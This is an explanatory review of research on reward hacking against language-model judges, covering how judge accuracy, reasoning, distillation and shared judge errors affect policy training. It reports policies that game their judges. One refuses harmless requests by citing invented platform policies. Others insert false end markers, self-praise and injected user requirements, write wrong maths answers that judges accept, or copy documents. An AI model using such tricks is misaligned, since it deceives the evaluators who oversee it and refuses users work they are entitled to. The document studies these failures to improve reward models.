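Small judges did need reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the MT-Bench chat benchmark. Comparing two answers in a single step seems too hard for such models, so reasoning helps them more than losing the uncertainty in their judgments hurts. Scoring each answer first can substitute for reasoning. When Prometheus scored both answers in one prompt, it reached 80.9% without a written explanation.

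This partly reconciles the findings with those of Jayarao and colleagues, whose judges were also small and picked the better of two answers. The reasoning also differed, since Qwen3 and RRM had learned to reason at length, while Wang, Zhang and Choi used one prompt per format to request a brief explanation from judges they had not tuned. Their result is therefore a warning about short, prompted reasoning in pointwise judging, and may not apply to judges trained to reason.

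### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten scalar reward models. To make the models differ, they flipped a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each model in turn served as the gold judge and the other nine as training judges, which gave 90 combinations. Writing G for the average gold score, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

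share achieved = (G after training on the training judge − G at the start) / (G after training on the gold judge − G at the start)

If the gold score starts at 1 and reaches 2 with the training judge but 3 with the gold judge, the share is 0.5.

The rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that accuracy predicted the order of the policies exactly. Accuracy was informative, but judges with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies and differ in over-optimisation. With one gold judge, the gold score hardly fell under any training judge, while with another it fell under nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues had shown, under their assumptions, that random noise alone should not cause such a fall, so some of the judges probably made systematic errors that optimisation could exploit.

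How informative accuracy was also depended on the choice of test answers. For PPO, it was most informative when the better answer in each pair ranked near the top by gold score and the worse one near the middle. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the judge must be reliable on those answers. Taking the test answers from the policy's starting model did not consistently help, perhaps because training soon moves the policy away from them.

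Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied how to design a more informative test. They used 14 published reward models for maths, where the correctness of an answer can serve as the gold score. For each model, they plotted the gold and training judges' scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence, as best-of-n sampling went up to 1,024 answers. They defined the degree of over-optimisation as

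γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. γ is positive whenever the training judge overstates the gains, even if the gold score never falls. Models with a lower γ generally produced better results under both best-of-n and PPO.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model calls per judge, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it with fewer calls. RewardBench's maths pairs, which set a correct human solution against a wrong one from GPT-4, explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one policy and 1% for another. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the GPT-4 ones 407, so a judge could do well by favouring the shorter solution. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the correct solutions step by step and compared each with nine wrong answers from various models. A judge passed only if it ranked the correct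 solution above all nine. This test explained 94% and 80% of the variation. However, the tests that best predicted γ did not always best predict the policy's results under PPO.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead of a gold judge. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading reward models scored them. The researchers turned each model's scores into preference pairs, trained a separate copy of Llama on each set with offline DPO, and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. After 12,190 votes, the best policy was rated 38 points above the original Llama, and four were rated slightly below it, though within the margin of error.

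A judge's accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than any other measure, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used accuracy in the judge's weakest categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but with only nine judges, all of them strong, even the direction of that correlation may not hold more widely. In offline DPO, the judge also never scores answers from the policy as it changes, so this experiment could miss much of the gaming that happens in online training.

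Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to RewardBench, strongly predict best-of-n results. But its developers found that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

None of these studies trained policies against reasoning judges, but they suggest that a large gap in accuracy on relevant answers may help predict which judge would train the better policy. A gap of one or two points, like the one between RRM and DirectJudge, is a poor predictor.

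### The spread of rewards

Accuracy depends only on how a judge ranks answers and ignores how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this spread affects how fast a policy learns. They define reward variance as the variance of the judge's scores across the answers a policy is likely to write to one prompt. For policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, they prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

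(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. A judge that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly and still give the policy little to learn from.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be far slower with a perfectly accurate judge than with an almost completely inaccurate one. For example, a judge that scores the best of 100 possible answers far above the rest but ranks the other 99 backwards gets only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs right, or 2%, yet it still pushes the policy towards the best answer. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which should partly offset a small spread in rewards, but the researchers report that their predictions also held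 in experiments with GRPO.

Reward variance describes how much a judge's scores differ between answers, whereas the uncertainty that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured is the range of scores a judge might give to one answer. Reasoning could lower reward variance by producing more ties on a coarse scale, or raise it by making verdicts more extreme. The variance also depends on the policy, so a judge that separates one policy's answers well may barely distinguish between another's.

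### Why equally accurate judges can teach different things

A static test uses fixed answers, but the policy's answers change during training. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of pairs in which one answer flatters the user. If flattering pairs make up 1% of the test set, the judge's accuracy is 89.4%. If the policy learns to flatter and these pairs become half of those judged during training, accuracy falls to 60%. Another judge with the same test score might not have this weakness.

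Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had higher static accuracy than their non-reasoning judges at every size. But during a single judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced better policies than a later one with 82.3%.

Even two judges with equal error rates on the policy's current answers can teach different things, because some errors change the policy more than others. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO. Let y⁺ be the answer that the gold judge prefers and y⁻ the other one, and write Δ for the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss:

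Δ = ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

If the training judge agrees with the gold judge, the loss is L₁ = −ln σ(βΔ). If it flips the label, the answers trade places and Δ changes sign, so the loss is L₂ = −ln σ(−βΔ). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the difference between the two losses is

L₂ − L₁ = ln[σ(βΔ)/σ(−βΔ)] = βΔ

Training follows the gradient of the loss, written ∇, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the policy's weights. The reference model π₀ is frozen and drops out, so a flipped label changes the gradient by

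∇L₂ − ∇L₁ = β∇Δ = β[∇ln π(y⁺) − ∇ln π(y⁻)]

The factor β is the same for every pair, but the bracket depends on the two answers. If raising the probability of either answer would change the weights in almost the same way, as with nearly identical answers, the two terms in the bracket almost cancel and the error does little harm. The error matters much more if the two changes would be in very different directions.

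Suppose the bracket has length 1 for nine pairs and length 10 for a tenth. Two judges that each mislabel one of the ten pairs are both 90% accurate. But with β at 0.02, an error on one of the first nine changes the gradient by 0.02, while an error on the tenth changes it by 0.2. The direction of the errors also matters, because errors that all favour the same feature, such as a stock opening line, add up, while unrelated errors partly cancel.

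In this online DPO set-up, the judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because training discards pairs on which the judge's two verdicts cancel out. Two equally accurate judges may therefore give the policy different training data. Raychev and colleagues suggest that these effects may explain their results, but they lack the gradient records needed to test this.

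## What did the Meta and Yale comparison of the two kinds of judge find?

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University trained the same three policies with reasoning and non-reasoning judges. Under every non-reasoning judge, the gold score eventually fell while the training judge's score rose towards its maximum. Under reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising. But this advantage depended on how the judges had learned to reason, and at least one of the high-scoring policies had learned to trick the gold judge.

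### The set-up

The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues, with language models in place of scalar reward models. The gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers chose it partly because its chain of thought is visible, so smaller judges can learn from it. They avoided using a Qwen3 model as the gold judge because all the training judges are Qwen3 models, which might have biased the comparison. The main experiments use pointwise judges and have four stages:

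1. The gold judge scores answers from 0 to 9. The prompts and answers come from Tulu 3, a public collection in which many different models answer a wide range of instructions.
2. Qwen3 models learn to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learn to output the score alone. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, go through distillation from the gold judge and then reinforcement learning.
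3. The judges' scores serve as rewards for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training uses GRPO for up to about 1,200 steps, on 117,000 prompts that played no part in training the judges.
4. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge both score the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The researchers trained the judges only on other models' answers. They left out the answers in Tulu 3 that came from an early version of Llama-3.1-8B, so that the judges would generalise better. The training data therefore included none of the kinds of answers that the policies would write late in training.

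The judging prompt guards against gaming by marking where the answer begins and ends and by instructing the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers added these safeguards after policies in preliminary runs produced such answers.

### How well the judges agreed with the gold judge

Before training any policies, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured static accuracy on 738 answers, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

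α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores. Observed disagreement compares the two judges' scores for the same answer, and chance disagreement compares scores paired at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers multiply alpha by 100.

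Fitting the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge to the gold scores raised its score from 41.7 to 87.8. Before fitting, the Qwen3 models agreed with the gold judge more closely when they reasoned, except for the smallest, which often skipped the reasoning even when it was switched on. Fitting made the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges much smaller.

The fitted 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached an alpha of 89.3. The 4-billion one reached 85.9, slightly below the 14-billion non-reasoning judge's 87.8. If we assume that randomly paired scores have an average squared difference of 12, the typical error on the 0–9 scale is 1.30 points for the 4-billion judge and 1.21 for the non-reasoning one. On 738 answers, such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Anyone choosing between these two judges by static accuracy would either pick the non-reasoning one or see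 no real difference.

### The reward curves

Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received the maximum score of 9 from that judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. By the end of training, all the policies showed severe over-optimisation, whichever policy the researchers started from. Larger judges generally produced a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the largest did not prevent it.

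The researchers tried a KL penalty only with the Llama policy. It did not help either, so they left it out of their other runs by default. In those runs, little besides GRPO's limit on each update kept the policies near their starting points.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum training score, but their gold scores rose too. This held for all six combinations of judge and policy. Non-reasoning judges of the same two sizes had failed, so judge size cannot explain the difference.

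Computation does not obviously explain the reasoning judge's advantage either. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge needs about 28 trillion operations to score the answer. A 4-billion-parameter judge that also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 16 trillion. In this example the reasoning judge is slower but uses less arithmetic, and it still produced the better-scoring policy.

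The gold score grew slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning does not allow such a pattern, because its slope always decreases as the policy moves further from its starting point. Either the policies suddenly began to move away from it faster, or they began writing a different kind of answer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the policies had found effective ways to earn high rewards. When they read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it did so by deceiving the judge. The late rise in its gold score therefore doesn't show that its answers improved.

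If training had stopped at step 600, the reasoning judges' advantage would have looked much smaller. The gold score kept rising in the other runs, so they do not show where it would peak or how far it would fall afterwards.

### Judge size

Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still over-optimised, but less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. Their gold score reached a higher peak and began to decline later in training. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score showed no visible decline.

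Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, also found that larger judges reduce gaming without eliminating it. All the judges in that experiment were non-reasoning. They read a school maths problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and said whether the solution was right. Because each problem has a known answer, the gold standard did not depend on another model's opinion. These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters and three judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

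| Judge size | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at the start | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judges accepted, and the smaller judges accepted more of them. Accuracy did not clearly improve under the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the judge may not be the cause, because rewarding the policy for correct answers did not clearly improve accuracy either. Accuracy stayed at about 32% with that reward, so the drops under the two smaller judges are more likely to have been caused by the judges.

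### Reasoning without distillation

Liu, Yu and colleagues next tested which part of the reasoning judges' training made the difference. They trained new 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges with reinforcement learning alone. These judges still reasoned before giving a score, but their training did not include the gold judge's reasoning.

Agreement with the gold judge fell by 0.8 points for the smaller judge and 3.3 for the larger one. The effect on the policies was much greater. All six received high scores from their training judges while their gold scores declined, much as happened with non-reasoning judges.

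Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough to stop policies from gaming the judge. Without distillation, the 4-billion-parameter judge lost less than a point of agreement, but the policies trained with it learned to game it, whereas with distillation their gold scores had kept rising. The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that supervising how a judge reasons may matter more than supervising only its verdicts.

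Reinforcement learning on scores does not check the reasoning. If long answers in the training data usually deserve high scores, a judge could write a plausible paragraph, give any long answer an 8, and receive a high reward most of the time. Distillation makes this less likely because the judge has to reproduce an argument about the particular answer. The researchers did not examine the judges' reasoning for such shortcuts, so this is only a possible explanation.

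An off-the-shelf reasoning judge did no better. The researchers tried the original Qwen3-4B, which had not been trained on the gold judge's scores or reasoning. It soon gave the policies high scores, but their scores from the gold judge improved only a little. These runs lasted only about 600 steps, and the fitted judges' largest gains came later than that, so a longer run might have ended differently.

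### Rubrics for a non-reasoning judge

If the gold judge's reasoning helps because it spells out what a good answer needs, a written rubric might give a non-reasoning judge the same benefit. To test this, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b write a list of criteria for each prompt. They gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge both when training it to score and when using it to train policies.

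The rubrics raised the original model's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. With them, the fitted judge's agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the 89.3 of the best pointwise reasoning judge. All three policies still gamed the fitted judge when it used the rubrics.

This is probably the clearest sign in the experiment that static accuracy can mislead. The rubric judge matched the best reasoning judge on ordinary answers, was almost twice its size, and had a rubric from the gold judge for every prompt. The gold judge wrote each rubric from the prompt and the general scoring rules before any answer existed, which may have been a limitation. A rubric can list what an essay on good habits should cover, but not every trick that a policy might find during training. The rubric judge also had to apply the whole list in a single step, without writing down whether the answer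 met each criterion.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

gpt-oss-120b can reason at low, medium or high effort. The main experiments used high effort. For this test, the researchers also distilled its low- and medium-effort reasoning into 8-billion-parameter judges, keeping only examples on which the gold judge reached the same decision as it did at high effort.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement with the gold judge | Training examples |
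|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 | 125,000 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 | 165,000 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 | 164,000 |

The policies learned to satisfy the low-effort judge soonest and gamed it more severely than the medium-effort one. The medium-effort judge produced higher gold scores, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average these were lower than the gold scores with the high-effort judge.

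More reasoning therefore went with better results at each step, but length was not the only difference between the judges. The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer training examples. The missing ones were those where brief reasoning had led the gold judge to a different score, so they were probably harder than average. The low-effort judge also agreed less with the gold judge, so from the start it made more errors that a policy could exploit. The medium- and high-effort judges are easier to compare because they had almost the same number of examples. But agreement still rose with length, so the experiment does not show what effect longer reasoning would have if two judges were equally accurate.

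### Pairwise judges

All the results so far come from judges that score one answer at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues also ran a smaller test of pairwise judging, with 8-billion-parameter judges and only the Llama policy. The judges were trained in the same ways as before, except that the label now identified the better of two answers.

Before fitting, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge's choice 79.8% of the time and the reasoning judge 85.0%. Fitting raised these figures to 90.0% and 94.8%. The win rates used as rewards during policy training always average one half within a group, so they cannot be used to track the policy's improvement. The researchers instead had the judges compare the policy's answers with fixed answers from GPT-4o.

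The pattern was the same as with pointwise judges. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge kept beating GPT-4o according to its own judge but did badly according to the gold judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well according to both judges, partly by producing answers that mislead judges.

In the pairwise test, choosing the judge with the higher static accuracy would have picked the right one. The reasoning judge made about half as many errors, 5.2% against 10.0%, a much wider gap than that between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter pointwise judges. The test therefore shows that the advantage of reasoning judges extends to pairwise judging, but it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of higher accuracy. It also used only one judge size and one policy.

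### What static accuracy missed

The pointwise judges can be ranked by their agreement with the gold judge and compared by what happened to the policies trained with them.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Declined |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B non-reasoning | 87.8 | Declined |
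| 8B reasoning, distilled at medium effort | 86.0 | Between the low- and high-effort results |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Declined |
| 4B reasoning, distilled at high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Declined |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at low effort | 79.9 | Declined more severely than at medium effort |

Three judges had agreement close to 86, but their results in training differed. One trained policies whose gold scores kept rising, one gave intermediate results, and one led to gaming. Average agreement was 87.6 for the two successful judges and 87.2 for the four judges in the table that had no distilled reasoning, and the gold score declined under all four.

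The static test could not detect this difference because its 738 answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data. The reward curves serve as a second test of agreement with the gold judge, on answers that the policies wrote. By the end of training, the non-reasoning judges no longer agreed with the gold judge on these answers, giving scores near 9 to ones it rated poorly. The distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges still agreed with the gold judge, as both gave those policies' answers high scores, even when the answers did not deserve them.

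A developer could check for this before a long run by having the gold judge rescore a few hundred of the policy's latest answers. This check would have revealed the non-reasoning judges' failure as it developed, but not the deceptive answers, because the gold judge accepted them.

### One gold judge in several roles

For each training example, a non-reasoning judge learned a single score, while a high-effort reasoning judge also learned nearly 1,000 tokens of the gold judge's analysis. The comparison therefore varies both whether the judge reasons and how much it learns about the gold judge's reasoning. Without training on that analysis, the reasoning judges lost their advantage. The results support the use of reasoning copied from the gold judge, but are much weaker evidence for reasoning in general. Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges used no distillation and whose gold judge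 does not reason, mostly found the opposite ranking.

A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its mistakes, which would not show up in the gold score. If a distilled judge learns from the gold judge to overrate answers with many headings, the policy can exploit this by adding more and more headings without being detected, because both judges' scores rise. If a non-reasoning judge overrates long answers but the gold judge does not, the gold judge gives the policy's long answers low scores, and the curves show severe over-optimisation.

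A rising gold score could mean that distilled judges are harder to game, or that they share the gold judge's weaknesses. The ablations fit both explanations. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning develops its own reasoning, so it may be less careful than the gold judge or may just make different mistakes. Longer distilled reasoning may help a judge check an answer more thoroughly or imitate the gold judge more closely.

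Separating these explanations requires a standard that had no part in training the judges. Human ratings would have been the most direct standard, but Liu, Yu and colleagues collected none. A second strong model would be a weaker check, because tricks that fool one language model often fool another.

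## Did the models trained by reasoning judges write better answers?

At least one of the models did not. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it refused harmless requests in a form that the gold judge rated as excellent. The two Qwen policies' gold scores also rose, but the researchers do not describe those policies' answers.

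### The refusals

In one example, from step 1,100, the user asks for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy's answer runs as follows:

1. It refuses, claiming that a platform policy forbids the request, and offers help with other things.
2. It adds a line marking the end of the response, although more text follows.
3. It comments that the refusal was correct and well explained.
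4. It sets out the supposed policy, which is invented and bans exactly what this user asked for.
5. It repeats several times that the request broke the policy and that the refusal was right.

The researchers inspected about 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout. It combines needless refusal, self-praise and prompt injection (placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as if it were instructions or facts from a trusted source).

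A judge cannot give every refusal a low score, because refusing is the right response to a harmful request. The policy learned to exploit this by making ordinary requests look forbidden.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop this by rewriting the gold judge's prompt. They changed its format, content and structure, described the specific trick, and added rules to the system prompt, which models are supposed to trust above other text. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind, but it still failed to detect the pattern.

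### How the gold judge accepted an invented rule

The researchers published the gold judge's chain of thought for this answer, which it scored 9. The judge starts with the user's request, then states that the policy disallows a 350-word essay. Its instructions contain no such policy, so the claim can only have come from the answer it was assessing. The judge then quotes only the part of the answer before the false end marker. It seems to have taken everything after the marker as background information, although its prompt defined the answer as all the text between two fixed markers.

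The rest of the judge's reasoning follows from that mistake. If the request is forbidden, a refusal is correct, and this one deserves a high score because it gives a reason and offers alternatives. The judge also checks for adversarial content, as its prompt requires, and finds none.

A judge is a language model that reads its instructions, the user's request and the answer as one continuous text. Markers show where the answer begins and ends, but the judge can still rely on claims made inside it. Reasoning makes a judge better at drawing conclusions from its premises, which does not help if the answer supplied a false premise. Once the judge repeats the answer's false claim that the request is disallowed, its later reasoning builds on that claim. A non-reasoning judge could be misled in the same way, but it would leave no record of how. A reasoning judge leaves a chain of thought, but this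 does not always show what determined the verdict.

### Results under a different judge

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark, which has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly on programming and maths. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. A score of 50% means the tested model is level with the baseline. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style.

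| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Both policies started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 rated their answers above its own and far above those of Nemotron, a Llama model almost nine times as large. Without the style correction, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model on the list.

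The pairwise policy used a different trick. In the published example, a user asks for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy writes a script, then restates the user's request with extra requirements, such as particular headings and a particular last word. It repeats the script in a form that meets them, praises the result and adds dozens of false end markers. GPT-4.1 treated the extra requirements as the user's. It marked down o3-mini's answer for ignoring them and rated the policy's answer significantly better. The policy's script would not run, because it calls a screenshot function that the video library does not have.

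On hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is instructed to write its own answer before judging the other two. This did not help in the screenshot example, because GPT-4.1 built the invented requirements into its own answer and wrote nearly the same script as the policy. The step may have been more useful against plain refusals. That would help explain why the pointwise policy scored so much lower on hard prompts than in creative writing, where the instructions do not include this step. Another possible reason is that a refusal compares badly with working code.

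The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not reach this level on Arena-Hard. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the starting models. The Qwen policies may have learned tricks that work only on the gold judge, or written ordinary answers of moderate quality.

Arena-Hard uses a different judge, different prompts and, for the pointwise policy, a different judging format, so the result shows that the tricks were not specific to the original set-up. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses. Gemini 2.5, which the benchmark also offers as a judge, would have been a more independent test. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

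### Resistance or shared errors?

The rising gold scores could reflect either resistance to over-optimisation or errors that the reasoning judges share with the gold judge. A simple model shows why the reward curves alone cannot decide between them. Let q be an answer's true quality, s the amount by which both judges overrate it, and e the additional amount by which only the training judge overrates it:

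gold score = q + s

training score = q + s + e

The gap between the two scores is e, and s cancels out. These invented numbers show what can follow:

| | q | s | e | Gold score | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Late, non-reasoning judge | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Late, distilled reasoning judge | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The gold judge prefers the last policy by four points, although its answers are three points worse than those of the policy above it.

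*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies gaming of rubric-based rewards, measures gaming by this gap but warns that the gold judge is not ground truth. It notes that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make the two curves diverge or hide a divergence. That holds for a constant error, but s grows as the policy learns to exploit it, which raises both curves equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge did not end up writing better answers. By the end of training, it was exploiting an error that both judges shared. They scored its refusals near the maximum, although a refusal is a bad response to someone who asks for an essay.

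A weaker form of the resistance explanation could still be true. The refusal strategy had to work on two reasoning judges, and the policy seems to have found it only late in training. Distillation may have removed the easier ways to game the judge and left only those that also work on its teacher. If so, the slow rise in the gold score before step 700 may have been a real improvement, and stopping then would have produced a better policy. The researchers published none of the policy's answers from before step 700.

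Some of the shared errors may come from distillation, since the policies that gamed the judges trained without distillation did not fool the gold judge. But distillation cannot explain why GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, made similar mistakes, so some errors are probably common to many language models.

### Shared errors checked against true answers

Maths problems allow a direct test of whether training improved the answers, because the correct answers are known. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. DPO training then made the accepted answers more likely. The model had to answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from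 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

Other judges then assessed the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each one accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
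| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

If Zhou had used Gemma as the gold judge, the published error rates imply that it would have accepted about 81% of all answers before training and 93% afterwards. The gold curve would have shown a clear improvement even though the policy had learned no maths.

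Rewarding the policy only when all three judges accepted an answer made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. An answer that several judges accept is therefore more likely to be accepted by another judge, whether or not it is right.

Zhou attributes the errors to the judge's tendency to follow the answer it is shown. Telling the judge to recompute the solution hardly helped, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own final answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. This helps only if the judge reaches its answer independently, which GPT-4.1 did not do in the screenshot example, and if the task has one correct answer, which an essay prompt does not. Zhou did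 not compare reasoning with non-reasoning judges, so the results show that judges share errors, but not whether reasoning makes this more or less common.

Judges also tend to reject some of the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges gave only a probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set a strict threshold for accepting it. The judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When trained with one of these judges, the Llama model learned to say "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about such capitals that it could answer correctly before training. It still gave the right capital for 94% of these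 refused questions when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

The overall accuracy and the share of refused questions did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because judges from different developers tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. But when Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, was the judge, neither trained model lost these capitals. A second judge can therefore be a useful check if it is strong enough not to share the first judge's weakness, though this is hard to know in advance.

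### Copied text that looks faithful

Another case with known answers comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using documents it is given. Developers often use judges that have no reference answers to check that the model's answer is faithful, meaning that the documents support it. The easiest way for a model to give a faithful answer is to copy the documents.

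In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies with GRPO and a related method. The rewards came from easily computed measures of word overlap, used as proxies for what faithfulness judges assess, and not from a judge of any kind. The policies learned to copy passages word for word. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, their accuracy averaged 0.21, against 0.51 for the untrained model, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, more copying went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.74). A judge without a reference answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

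A common faithfulness score also hid part of the problem. It returned no result for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the untrained model, so the average left out many of the affected answers. One attempted remedy, a penalty for bad formatting, backfired. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned up the text.

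Not all of the gaming reduced accuracy. Some policies repeated the question inside tags, which cluttered the output but left the answer intact. Copying reduced accuracy when it replaced the answer, but the answer remained when a policy stated it first.

This experiment shows that answers can lose more than half their accuracy and still have the property a judge checks for, but it cannot show what a policy would learn from a reasoning judge because its rewards measured word overlap. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) is closer to training with a judge, since its rewards came from a checker that tests whether the passages support each sentence. Its policies also learned to copy. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. With a penalty on copying, the policy declined to answer most questions.

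### What human ratings would add

The refusals are plainly bad answers, so human ratings would be more useful for the runs that Liu, Yu and colleagues did not describe. If people rated the Qwen policies' late answers above their early ones, as the gold judge did, the case for resistance to over-optimisation would be much stronger. If human ratings fell while the gold score rose, the difference would measure the shared error directly.

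Such a study could be small. The main experiment has three starting models and six policies trained with the distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges. Rating 100 answers from each starting model, and 100 from each policy at both step 600 and step 1,200, would take 1,500 ratings. The ratings at step 600 would show whether the policies improved before the gold scores began to climb quickly. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges would also be worth rating, because answers that the gold judge scored poorly may still have been more useful than a refusal.

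Zhou cites earlier work in which people, like reward models, sometimes preferred convincing answers to correct ones, and in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their raters. Raters would therefore need time to check facts and run code, since a quick reader might well have accepted the screenshot script.

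## Why did a second comparison favour judges that do not reason?

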